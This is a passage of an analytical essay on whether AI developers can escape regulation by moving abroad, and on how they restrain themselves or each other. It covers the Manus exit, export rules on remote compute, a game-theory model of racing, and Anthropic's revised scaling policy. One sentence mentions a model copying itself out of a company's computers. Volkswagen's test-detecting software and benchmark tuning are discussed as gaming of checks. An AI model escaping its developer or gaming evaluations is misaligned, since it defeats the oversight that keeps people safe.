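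The companies themselves are no worse off. Each still gets a return of 0.2, because what it takes with it makes up for what it helped destroy. The loss falls on anyone who depends on the group's output and can't leave, which for AI would mostly be the public.

### Five things a developer can move

"Leaving" can mean several different things for a company, and they have different effects.

| What moves | What the developer can avoid | What the old government can still reach |
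|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Taxes and duties on resident companies | Local sales, offices and staff |
| Training computers | Local limits on land, power or training | The company itself, and sometimes the chips |
| Staff | Duties that apply to people working in the country | Citizens, through their nationality |
| Product launch | Rules on what companies may sell there | Whatever else the company does there |
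| Legal entity | Rules for companies registered there | Founders, technology and assets still in the country |

Developers have withheld or delayed products more often than they have used any of the other options. Google opened its Bard chatbot to most of the world in May 2023 but did not add the EU until two months later. Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its AI features in the EU, and released them there the following spring. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora outside the EU in December 2024 and brought it to the EU in February 2025. Meta went further and barred companies based in the EU from using the image-reading versions of its Llama models.

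These examples are weak evidence that AI safety rules drive products away. The companies mostly blamed data protection and competition law, and most of the AI Act's duties did not yet apply. The delays were also mostly short. When Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy, made changes and restored access four weeks later. That May its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the coming AI Act. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave.

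A developer's own government can also take its products out of foreign markets. In June 2026, a US directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 model and to Mythos 5. According to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone on 12 June. The government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, except on access to Mythos 5 for organisations outside the United States.

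Austria urged the EU to host Anthropic, according to The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026). Anthropic did not move, and it later listed its shares in New York. Toma (2026), in *You Can’t Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, explains why moving would have achieved little. A company that moved its offices to Vienna would still need American chips and cloud services, and Toma puts the American share of the world's frontier computing at about three-quarters. The US government could therefore still restrain the company by cutting off any one of the things it depends on.

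No frontier developer appears to have moved its headquarters to another country, but the threat of leaving has come up within the United States. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring needed the consent of California's attorney general, and that September the Wall Street Journal reported that executives had discussed leaving the state if officials blocked it. The company said it had no plans to leave. In October, the attorney general agreed not to oppose the restructuring and announced that OpenAI had promised to stay in California.

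Staff are easier to move than data centres, but governments can still restrict their work abroad. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and permanent residents, wherever they worked, from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence. American engineers left some Chinese chip companies within days.

### Manus

Manus, which makes an AI agent, tried the most complete exit so far by moving its legal entity, its headquarters and most of its remaining staff. It isn't a frontier developer, since it built its agent largely on other companies' models.

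The parent company of the AI startup Manus, Butterfly Effect, began in Beijing in 2022. After the American investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round in May 2025, Manus closed its Chinese offices, laid off dozens of people and moved to Singapore. Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that Manus didn't seek approval from Chinese regulators. The move allowed Manus to avoid American limits on investment in Chinese AI companies and Chinese limits on sending technology abroad. In December 2025 Meta announced it was buying Manus for about $2 billion.

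China's commerce ministry opened an investigation in January 2026. In March officials summoned two of the founders to Beijing for talks and later barred them from leaving the country. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it.

At the time it wasn't clear that China could make this happen. Manus was a Singaporean company, its staff had already moved into Meta's offices there, and AsiaOne's *Meta pokes holes in China's great AI firewall* argued that Beijing had limited leverage over Meta, whose apps don't operate in China. But Manus resumed independent operations under its founders on 1 September, and Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) reports that Tencent and other earlier shareholders had bought it back from Meta for $2 billion. China may have succeeded partly because Meta had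 business to lose there, as Chinese companies bought about a tenth of its advertising in 2023.

China reversed the sale of Manus but not its move to Singapore. Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus annonce reprendre ses activités de manière indépendante* reports that the company is still based there and that nobody had dismantled a completed deal in the AI sector before. *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, cites analysts who say the same procedure applies to investors from every country. Business Standard quotes Carl Li, a lawyer at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun, as saying that regulators may now consider where a company developed its technology, where its founders live and how it left the country, as well as where it is registered.

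The outcome depended on the founders being within China's reach. If they had stayed in Singapore, China would have had to rely on Meta's business interests and on the earlier Chinese shareholders. An exit ban can also backfire by prompting future founders to leave earlier and take their families with them.

### Data centres after the midterm elections

Anger about data centres' use of electricity and water helped the Democrats win control of Congress in November 2026. Several of their candidates for governor had promised to halt new construction. Sunnucks's *Data center diaspora* reports that, according to a Goldman Sachs analysis, such halts could delay up to 45% of planned US data centres. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic also describes looking abroad to "reduce concentration risks".

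Press reports have placed a $15 billion Google investment in three different countries, and there are in fact three investments.

- Finland: Hale (2026), in *Google to invest $15 billion in AI infrastructure in Finland*, reported this on 9 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google will invest €13bn in four Finnish data centre sites*, gives the amount in euros and says Google will spend it in 2027 and 2028.
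- Malaysia: Google announced this on 4 November, also for 2027 and 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Google to invest US$15 billion in Malaysia in 2027 and 2028*. It covers new campuses in two states, as well as clean energy, water supply and training.
- India: protesters there object to a $15 billion Google data centre because they fear for their water, according to the Russian-language *Google вложит $15 млрд в дата-центры Малайзии* (2026).

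The Malaysian announcement came a day after the vote, but the election can't have caused a plan on that scale, and Google announced the Finnish plan two months earlier. Sunnucks quotes one executive who called the trend "diversification, not an exodus", which seems right. Another expected data centres that train models to move abroad more readily than those that answer American users' requests, which need to be near the users. If he is right, training new models, which safety regulators might most want to control, is also the easiest activity to relocate.

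Moving a data centre abroad brings it under another government's rules. A Finnish regulator halted work at two Google sites in October until Google completed environmental assessments, according to Fakti.bg's *Google to Invest $15 Billion in Malaysia*, and Malaysia now checks that there is enough power and water before it approves a project. Google remains an American company wherever its computers are, so Congress could still regulate how it trains models in Finland. But a state governor's ban on construction would not apply there, and an inspector who could enter only American buildings could not inspect the Finnish sites.

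### How governments restrict exit

Until late 2026, Chinese companies could avoid American chip controls without leaving China. They couldn't buy the most advanced chips, but apparently they could rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips as companies built data centres there to serve customers in China.

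On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that controls exports, filed a rule intended to stop companies from avoiding existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). It took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it gives a large amount of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. This is low for frontier developers, which train on tens of thousands of such chips or more.

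The licence requirement applies wherever the data centre is and whenever the chips left the United States. For example, a data centre in Malaysia needs a licence to start serving a Chinese company above the limit, even with chips it already owns. Providers that were already serving such companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

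A company that really moved its headquarters out of China, as Manus did, might fall outside a test based on headquarters. Jones Day describes a wider test that also covers companies owned or controlled by people or entities in China. If that reading is correct, changing the legal entity wouldn't be enough to avoid the test.

The rule may not survive a challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS previously advised that its export rules didn't cover renting out computing power, and supported a bill in Congress to change this. That suggests the agency doubted it already had the authority to restrict rentals. BIS now says such rentals have been illegal since 2023.

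The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. However, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt, subject to reporting. The rule therefore did not stop these companies from building in Malaysia.

Four days later, on 20 November, President Trump threatened to create one. He said "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries" and promised "a tremendous tax" on those that did. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he singled out a project in Finland. The project was presumably Google's, which is how the BBC understood it, according to TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*.

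Trump's threat to penalise US tech companies has no policy behind it yet. He gave no details and said he hadn't told his own officials, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies*. IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026) points out that the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, and that a tariff wouldn't fit because a data centre in Finland isn't an import. Earlier in 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the president can't use his emergency economic powers to impose tariffs.

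Threats like Trump's on AI data centres could backfire. In The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, David Bach, president of the Swiss business school IMD, said that companies want more stable jurisdictions and that the United Arab Emirates could gain from this. Abu Dhabi already has a large data centre planned with OpenAI and Nvidia. Bach was speaking in Dubai to a local newspaper, and no company has yet said it is moving for this reason.

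### Rules on location and rules on sales

Whether a developer can escape a rule by leaving the country depends largely on what the rule applies to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country introduces a safety rule that costs a developer $2 billion a year to follow. Moving abroad would cost $1 billion once, and losing the country's customers would cost $6 billion a year in profit. The table shows what each choice costs the developer, in billions of dollars.

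| Rule | The developer's choice | First year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to developers located in the country | Stay and comply | 2 | 10 |
| | Move abroad and keep selling | 1 | 1 |
| Applies to anyone who sells in the country | Stay and comply | 2 | 10 |
| | Move abroad and comply | 3 | 11 |
| | Stop selling | 6 | 30 |

Under the location rule, the developer leaves and recovers the cost of moving in six months. The country loses the company but is no safer, because the same models are still sold there. Under the sales rule, moving only adds to the developer's costs, so it stays and complies. Over five years, the location rule would keep the developer only if it cost less than $0.2 billion a year, while the sales rule would work at any cost up to $6 billion a year.

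Whether the sales rule works depends on the size of the market. In a country where the developer earns only $0.5 billion a year, it would stop selling rather than spend $2 billion to comply. But if ten such countries adopted the same rule, and the developer could satisfy all of them with one set of tests, it would comply to keep $5 billion a year. This is a strong reason for small countries to share a rule, as the EU's members do.

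The same arithmetic can explain why developers delay products much more often than they leave. Suppose launching a new model in the country six months earlier would bring in $0.3 billion, but rushing the paperwork would cost $0.5 billion. The developer would delay the launch, but it would not leave the market.

The EU AI Act mainly regulates sales. It applies to anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and to foreign companies whose systems produce output for use in the EU. Most foreign developers of general-purpose models must appoint a representative in the EU. The European Commission can fine a general-purpose developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company that moved from Paris to California would still have to comply with the Act if it kept its European customers.

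So far developers have behaved as the example predicts. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, none of them European, signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025. Meta refused to sign but kept its AI assistant on sale in Europe, where the Act also applies to companies that didn't sign. This is a weak test, because the Commission couldn't enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models before August 2026.

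Toma argues that the EU's power to set rules for the world, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford called the "Brussels Effect", is weaker for AI because Europe has so little computing power. This seems to confuse attracting frontier developers, which requires computing power, with setting conditions on what they sell, which requires only customers. Europe's lack of computing power does matter if Washington cuts off access, as it did in June, because Europe can't set conditions on a product that isn't for sale there.

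A sales rule also has little effect on a developer with nothing to lose in that market. When Italy's data protection authority questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. Anyone could still download the model's weights, which DeepSeek releases for free.

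The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, used trade restrictions to deal with countries that stayed out. Its members agreed to cut their production and use of CFCs, which were then common in refrigerators and spray cans, but factories could have moved to non-member countries. Members therefore agreed not to import CFCs from non-members, and later not to export to them either. They also restricted imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. Non-members that could show they were meeting the treaty's limits were exempt.

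By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol, and production of CFCs has almost stopped. The economist Scott Barrett argues that the treaty's limits on trade with non-members made joining worthwhile for each country once enough others had joined. It also helped that chemical companies had found substitutes at a reasonable price and that a fund paid for poorer countries to switch. AI developers have no cheap substitute for a more capable model, so a similar treaty would have to rely more on its trade limits.

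### Models that never go on sale

The Montreal negotiators also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them. In 1993 the members decided this was impractical because a customs officer can't tell how a board was cleaned.

Rules on sales have the same gap for AI. A developer can train a powerful model and use it only internally, to write software or design the next model. Under the AI Act's preamble, a model doesn't count as on the market if its developer uses it purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. In the example with the $2 billion rule, the developer could sell an older model that passes the tests, keep its $6 billion and never submit the new one. Yet some of the worst possible accidents, such as a model copying itself out of the company's computers,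 can happen even if the model is never sold.

When factories in eastern China illegally resumed making CFCs after 2012, monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped scientists trace the gas. A model running inside a company leaves no comparable trace. Satellite images and electricity use can reveal a large data centre, but not what its computers are doing.

A government can regulate internal use directly if it has power over the developer. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But a rule on internal use can't rely on the threat of lost sales in the same way, so a developer that dislikes it has more reason to move. In the example, such a rule would work like the location rule, and the developer would leave after six months.

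Controls on chips may close part of this gap, because they can still govern how companies use the chips after export. The American rule of November 2026 limits how Chinese companies use chips they rent in Malaysia. It does not similarly limit an American developer that uses its own model in its own data centre there.

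## What changes because developers choose their strategies deliberately?

A company that moves its data centres abroad to escape a rule has read the rule and compared the costs, while a tumour cell evades the immune system without any such deliberation. Economists debated how much this difference matters long before anyone applied the question to AI.

### Alchian and Penrose

In 1950 most economists assumed that firms maximise their profits. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that a firm facing an uncertain future can't do that. Each choice has a range of possible results and the ranges overlap, so the firm can't know which choice will turn out best. He thought economists could still predict what an industry would do, because under competition only firms that make a profit last, whatever they intended.

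Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, with petrol stations on only one of them. Soon the only people still moving are on that road. An observer might credit them with foresight, although they were only lucky. If the petrol stations moved to another road, the traffic would seem to follow them, even though no driver had changed course.

His example about wages is closer to AI. Suppose wages rise and every employer says he has kept the same number of staff. Firms that happen to use less labour now have lower costs and are more likely to survive, so the average firm ends up using less labour. Similarly, if the AI developers that do the least safety testing grow fastest, the average AI model could go through less testing even if every developer could truthfully say it hadn't cut its own.

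Alchian left foresight out of his model only because he wanted to show how much selection could do alone. He then added it back, mainly as trial and error and imitation of successful firms, and insisted that he wasn't denying that people pursue goals.

The economist Edith Penrose attacked this reasoning in a 1952 article, *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm*. According to Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, she argued that an analogy explains something only if the two cases have enough in common. She thought firms and organisms don't, because people run firms to make money, and a theory without motives leaves out the main cause of what firms do. She wrote that calling innovations chance mutations leaves them "essentially unexplained". She also thought that talk of natural selection gave the growth of firms an "aura" of naturalness and distracted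 people from questions of ethics and public policy. She cited John D. Rockefeller, who had compared a large business to a prize rose that a gardener grows by sacrificing the buds around it.

Penrose's 1955 alternative was that firms tend to grow, but their growth depends on what people want, usually profit. Levallois links Penrose's hostility to biological analogies partly to the politics of the time. Penrose became more sympathetic to evolutionary economics later in life.

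Alchian seems right that a developer's position relative to its rivals matters more than its intentions. He compared a market to a race in which the fastest runner wins even if they all loaf. If every AI developer slowed down equally, none would lose its place, but good intentions won't keep a careful developer at the frontier if its customers leave.

However, Alchian's method predicts averages across many firms, and only a handful of companies build frontier AI. One chief executive's decision can change the whole industry before selection has had any effect. AI developers also don't yet need profits to survive. OpenAI lost billions of dollars in both 2024 and 2025 but kept growing because investors expected profits later. Which AI developers survive therefore depends on investors' forecasts, which fits Penrose's account better than Alchian's. Penrose also worried about treating human choices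 as natural processes. Developers can do this when they say that somebody will build a dangerous system whatever they do, which makes a decision by a few boards seem inevitable.

### Who does the breeding

Developers also choose which AI systems survive. Hendrycks's argument that competition will make AI systems selfish relies on a minimal definition of natural selection. Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development meets this definition, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders killed dogs that attacked people, or stopped them from reproducing, and many breeds became meek. Selfish traits help an animal in almost any environment, so blind selection tends to favour them, but guided selection favours whatever traits the breeder wants.

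Deliberate selection makes the people who breed AI systems responsible for the results. An army that selects AI systems for lethality will get lethal ones, so Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe. Breeders can also go wrong through ignorance. Growers who knew nothing of genes sometimes produced poisonous potatoes, and AI developers still can't fully explain how their models work. Boudry and Friederich argue that to remain in charge, people must keep control of the decisions to copy, distribute and retire AI systems, and make those decisions according to some overall plan.

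Boudry and Friederich don't say who would draw up the breeding plan. For now, several rival developers breed AI systems, each for its own customers. Boudry and Friederich admit that competition can produce results nobody intended, but they note that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite commercial and national rivalry. For example, security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to legal settlements that contributed to the airline Pan Am's bankruptcy.

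But an airline's customers are at risk themselves if a plane crashes, while the people harmed by a dangerous AI model may never have bought it. Customers will therefore push AI developers towards safety less strongly than passengers push airlines, and safety has to depend more on regulation and liability law. Boudry and Friederich's argument is a good answer to the claim that competition will breed selfish AI, but a weaker one to the worry about companies racing each other, since a developer can breed an obedient model and still release it too early.

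### Changing a rule at once

Full policing might take billions of generations to evolve, but a company can adopt or abandon a safety rule at one board meeting. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety policy from September 2023, was the first of its kind. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the EU built on them.

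A company that chooses its strategy deliberately can also accept a gain that helps its rivals more than itself, as the lone policing company in the five-company example would have to. Even a company that hated falling behind would accept the gain, unless it minded each point of its rivals' lead more than 2.7 times as much as losing a point of its own.

If policing costs the same however little the industry produces, a lone company loses by policing, so selection can't easily get it started. But five companies can agree to start together, and if all police equally, each gets a payoff of 0.260 instead of 0.200. However, each could then get 0.264 by quietly stopping while the other four carried on, so the agreement needs something to keep companies from breaking it.

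### When a promise to match a rival holds

Developers could make conditional commitments, promising to restrain themselves only while rivals do the same or a stated condition is met. Such a promise achieves nothing in a one-time race, where racing is always the better choice for each developer. If the race repeats, a developer that cheats in one round risks retaliation in the next.

Suppose the race between two developers starts again with each generation of models. In every round each developer expects, as before, 0.475 if both are careful and 0.425 if both race, and one that races against a careful rival expects 0.63. Each promises to be careful until the other races, and to race in every round after that. Let δ be the weight that a developer gives to the next round's return compared with this one's. Staying careful is worth 0.475/(1 − δ) in total. Racing now is worth 0.63 once and 0.425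 in every later round, or 0.63 + 0.425δ/(1 − δ). Staying careful is at least as good if

*δ ≥ (0.63 − 0.475)/(0.63 − 0.425) ≈ 0.76*

The numerator is what a developer gains in the round when it cheats. The denominator is the difference between the payoff from cheating and the payoff from the mutual racing that follows. The weight δ reflects both the developer's patience and the chance of another round. A company that values next year's dollar at 90 cents would need to be about 84% sure that the race will continue next year.

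Changing the assumptions moves the threshold a long way.

| Assumption | Lowest δ at which mutual care is stable |
|---|---|
| The rival responds after one round of racing | 0.76 |
| The rival notices and responds only after two rounds | 0.87 |
| The rival notices and responds only after four rounds | 0.93 |
| A disaster ends the contest for good, and not just one round's prize | 0.59 |
| Racing once brings a 10% chance of a decisive lead | 0.84 |
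| Racing once brings a 20% chance of a decisive lead | 0.95 |
| Racing once brings a 25% chance of a decisive lead | No δ is high enough |

Secrecy makes the promise harder to keep because a developer that cheats collects 0.63 for longer. Fear of a permanent disaster makes it easier to keep because racing puts every later round at risk.

The last three rows assume that a decisive lead lets the racer earn 0.63 in every later round. The rival can never catch up, so its threat to race no longer deters the leader. If q is the chance of such a lead, the condition becomes δ × (1 − q) ≥ 0.76. Once q passes about 24%, even a developer that cares as much about the distant future as about today will race. This limit would be lower if a decisive lead were worth more than 0.63 a round, as it probably would be.

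A developer that believes it can gain a decisive lead has a reason to break a promise of restraint, even if the belief is wrong. If it expects the first AI system that can do AI research to improve itself beyond anyone's reach, it will see the next round of competition as the last one that matters. The developers with the most dramatic expectations of AI therefore have the strongest reason to break such a promise, even if they also fear AI the most. Their rivals can work this out and may race first.

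Repeated interaction doesn't guarantee that developers will take care, even when δ is high. If two developers each expect the other to race in every round, each does best by racing too. Whether they race or take care depends on what they expect of each other, and public promises can change those expectations if rivals believe them.

### Planning around a rule

Foresight also helps companies get round rules. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting about 482,000 diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests. The software used clues such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running, and switched the pollution controls fully on during a test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

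Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties. Researchers at West Virginia University caught the cheating, which official tests had missed, by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Volkswagen then blamed technical problems for more than a year, and confessed only when regulators refused to approve its models for the next year.

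Cancers also evade detection, but only through mutations that happen to occur. Volkswagen's engineers could study the emissions test procedure and design a car to pass it, so a test that everyone knows in advance works less well against companies than against cells.

The nearest documented equivalent among AI developers involved a ranking and broke no law. In April 2025 Meta advertised its Llama 4 models with a high score on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. The score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. LMArena said Meta's interpretation of the site's policy didn't match what the site expected of developers.

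Numerical thresholds let companies plan in a different way, by designing products that fall just under the limit. The American export controls of October 2022 covered chips that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips. Within weeks Nvidia was legally offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with the links slowed to just below the limit. It later sold a similar version of its next chip, called the H800. The United States changed the criteria in October 2023 to cover both the A800 and the H800. DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train the V3 model it released in December 2024.

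AI laws have thresholds too. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's frontier law starts at 10²⁶. A developer could train a model to just below a threshold and improve it afterwards. California's law partly prevents this by also counting the computing power used for later fine-tuning. There seems to be no public evidence that a frontier developer has deliberately kept a model below a legal threshold, though outsiders would find this hard to detect.

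Companies can also try to influence a rule before it is adopted. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system and that the AI Act should not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, according to documents obtained by *Time* magazine. In May 2023 its CEO, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for a new agency to license powerful models. The final Act put general-purpose models in a separate category with lighter duties than high-risk systems, but many companies and governments had argued over this, so the outcome doesn't prove that OpenAI's lobbying worked.

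In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill, SB 1047, that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill's enforcement, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a new political fund that started with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. In Frank's model, by contrast, group members can influence how much policing they face only by doing some of it themselves.

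### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

A company can even have reason to avoid thresholds that it set for itself. From 2023 Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach the next capability level and the safeguards for that level weren't ready.

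A footnote qualified the promise. In the first version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, extended this to any case where another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the US government to act. The promise therefore depended on what rivals did long before 2026, but Williams and Freund say that many people took it as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

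Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It will also publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public but "not hard commitments". Stronger measures, such as security that could stop a state from stealing a model, are now recommendations that Anthropic won't promise to follow alone.

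An appendix lists the commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic's current test is whether a model could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

| What Anthropic must first establish | What it then promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
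| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

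The table leaves out what may be the most likely case, in which Anthropic is level with two rivals and one of them is careless. Neither promise to delay applies in that case.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the risk to the world depends on what all developers do. It argues that if it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic is assuming that it is more careful than the developers that would overtake it. That may be true, but Anthropic is judging itself, as with OpenAI's Charter.

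The repeated race gives some support to Anthropic's position. If one developer paused regardless of what its rival did, the rival would earn 0.63 in every round and have no reason to slow down. A conditional promise to pause would give the rival some reason to slow down.

But a conditional promise influences rivals only if they can tell what would trigger it. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies. The second commitment requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so a single secretive company could prevent it from taking effect.

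The starting point also matters. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy began with strong safeguards and lowered them if rivals didn't follow, while the new one begins with weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals do. In the repeated race, two developers that start out careful and then copy each other's last move stay careful and earn 0.475 a round. Two that start by racing and follow the same rule keep racing and earn 0.425. If one starts out careful and the other starts by racing, they take turns racing and average 0.45. Anthropic keeps its existing protections, so it isn't simply racing, but it now waits for others to move on the most demanding safeguards.

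Anthropic's second reason for changing its policy was that the old thresholds gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher level, because doing so would have led to very costly measures or a pause. This is unusually direct evidence that thresholds can distort a developer's judgement, since it comes from the developer itself.

The new policy reduces the incentive but doesn't remove it. Anthropic dropped its threshold for a model that could do the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It used to promise a formal case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels once a model reached that threshold. Anthropic still decides for itself whether a model is highly capable, and if it decides one is, it could have to delay. It must bring in an outside reviewer only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out a great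 deal.

Karnofsky (2026), who had led the rewrite at Anthropic, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He said the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had always said it might if others didn't make similar commitments, but that people could easily get the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". One commenter replied that Anthropic employees had given exactly that impression, telling the commenter in almost every conversation on the subject that the policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

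Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the change but came to accept it. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and thought it better for the company to say so than to keep the promise and later use the footnote to escape it. That does seem more honest. But rivals have now watched Anthropic rewrite its best-known promise before the situation it was meant for arose, and they may put less faith in the conditional promises that replaced it. Anthropic updated the policy three more times in April and May, and version 3.4, which took effect in July, keeps the appendix on competitors.

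Williams and Freund also think a real pause would have been a credible sign of danger that might have moved others to act. They expect much less reaction to a Risk Report in which Anthropic calls a risk unacceptably high and justifies going ahead. Anthropic says the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers. Williams and Freund argue that, by that logic, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation. Karnofsky says sufficient regulation doesn't look likely.

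## Have AI developers restrained themselves or one another in 2026?

Between July and December 2026, several AI developers paused training, delayed models and publicly agreed that the industry should slow down, though no American law required any of this. The period is therefore a rough test of how much restraint developers show without an outside enforcer, although lawsuits and the prospect of regulation put some pressure on them throughout.

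| Event | Who bore the cost | Did rivals follow? | Who outside could check? | What came out afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, 28 July | Nobody | Staff of nearly a dozen companies signed | Nothing to check | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 3 September |
| OpenAI's first pause, August | OpenAI | Anthropic paused some work too, after incidents of its own | Outsiders studied the incident but not the pause | GPT-6 Astra |
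| Anthropic's pauses, summer | Anthropic | Overlapped with OpenAI's | Evaluators, in part | Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September | Anthropic, slightly | OpenAI matched one pledge | Evaluators, in part | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| OpenAI's second pause and shelved model, late September | OpenAI | Apparently not | Apparently nobody | Other top models, but not GPT-6.1 Astra in October |
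| White House accord, 29 September | Six signers, slightly | They signed together | An outside auditor for each company | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 9 November |
| Anthropic's delay, announced 30 November | Anthropic | Apparently not | Nobody saw the original date | Too early to tell |

### The employees' letter and the summer pauses

More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July. According to Fortune (2026), they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by SmarterX). They wanted the ability to slow down later, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

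Signing required no sacrifice from the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, but OpenAI's endorsement, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that on the day Zhao signed, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

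The signers described a problem much like the one in the two-developer race. They wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and lawyers later used the phrase against the signers' employers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American companies and officials fear that slowing alone would give China the lead.

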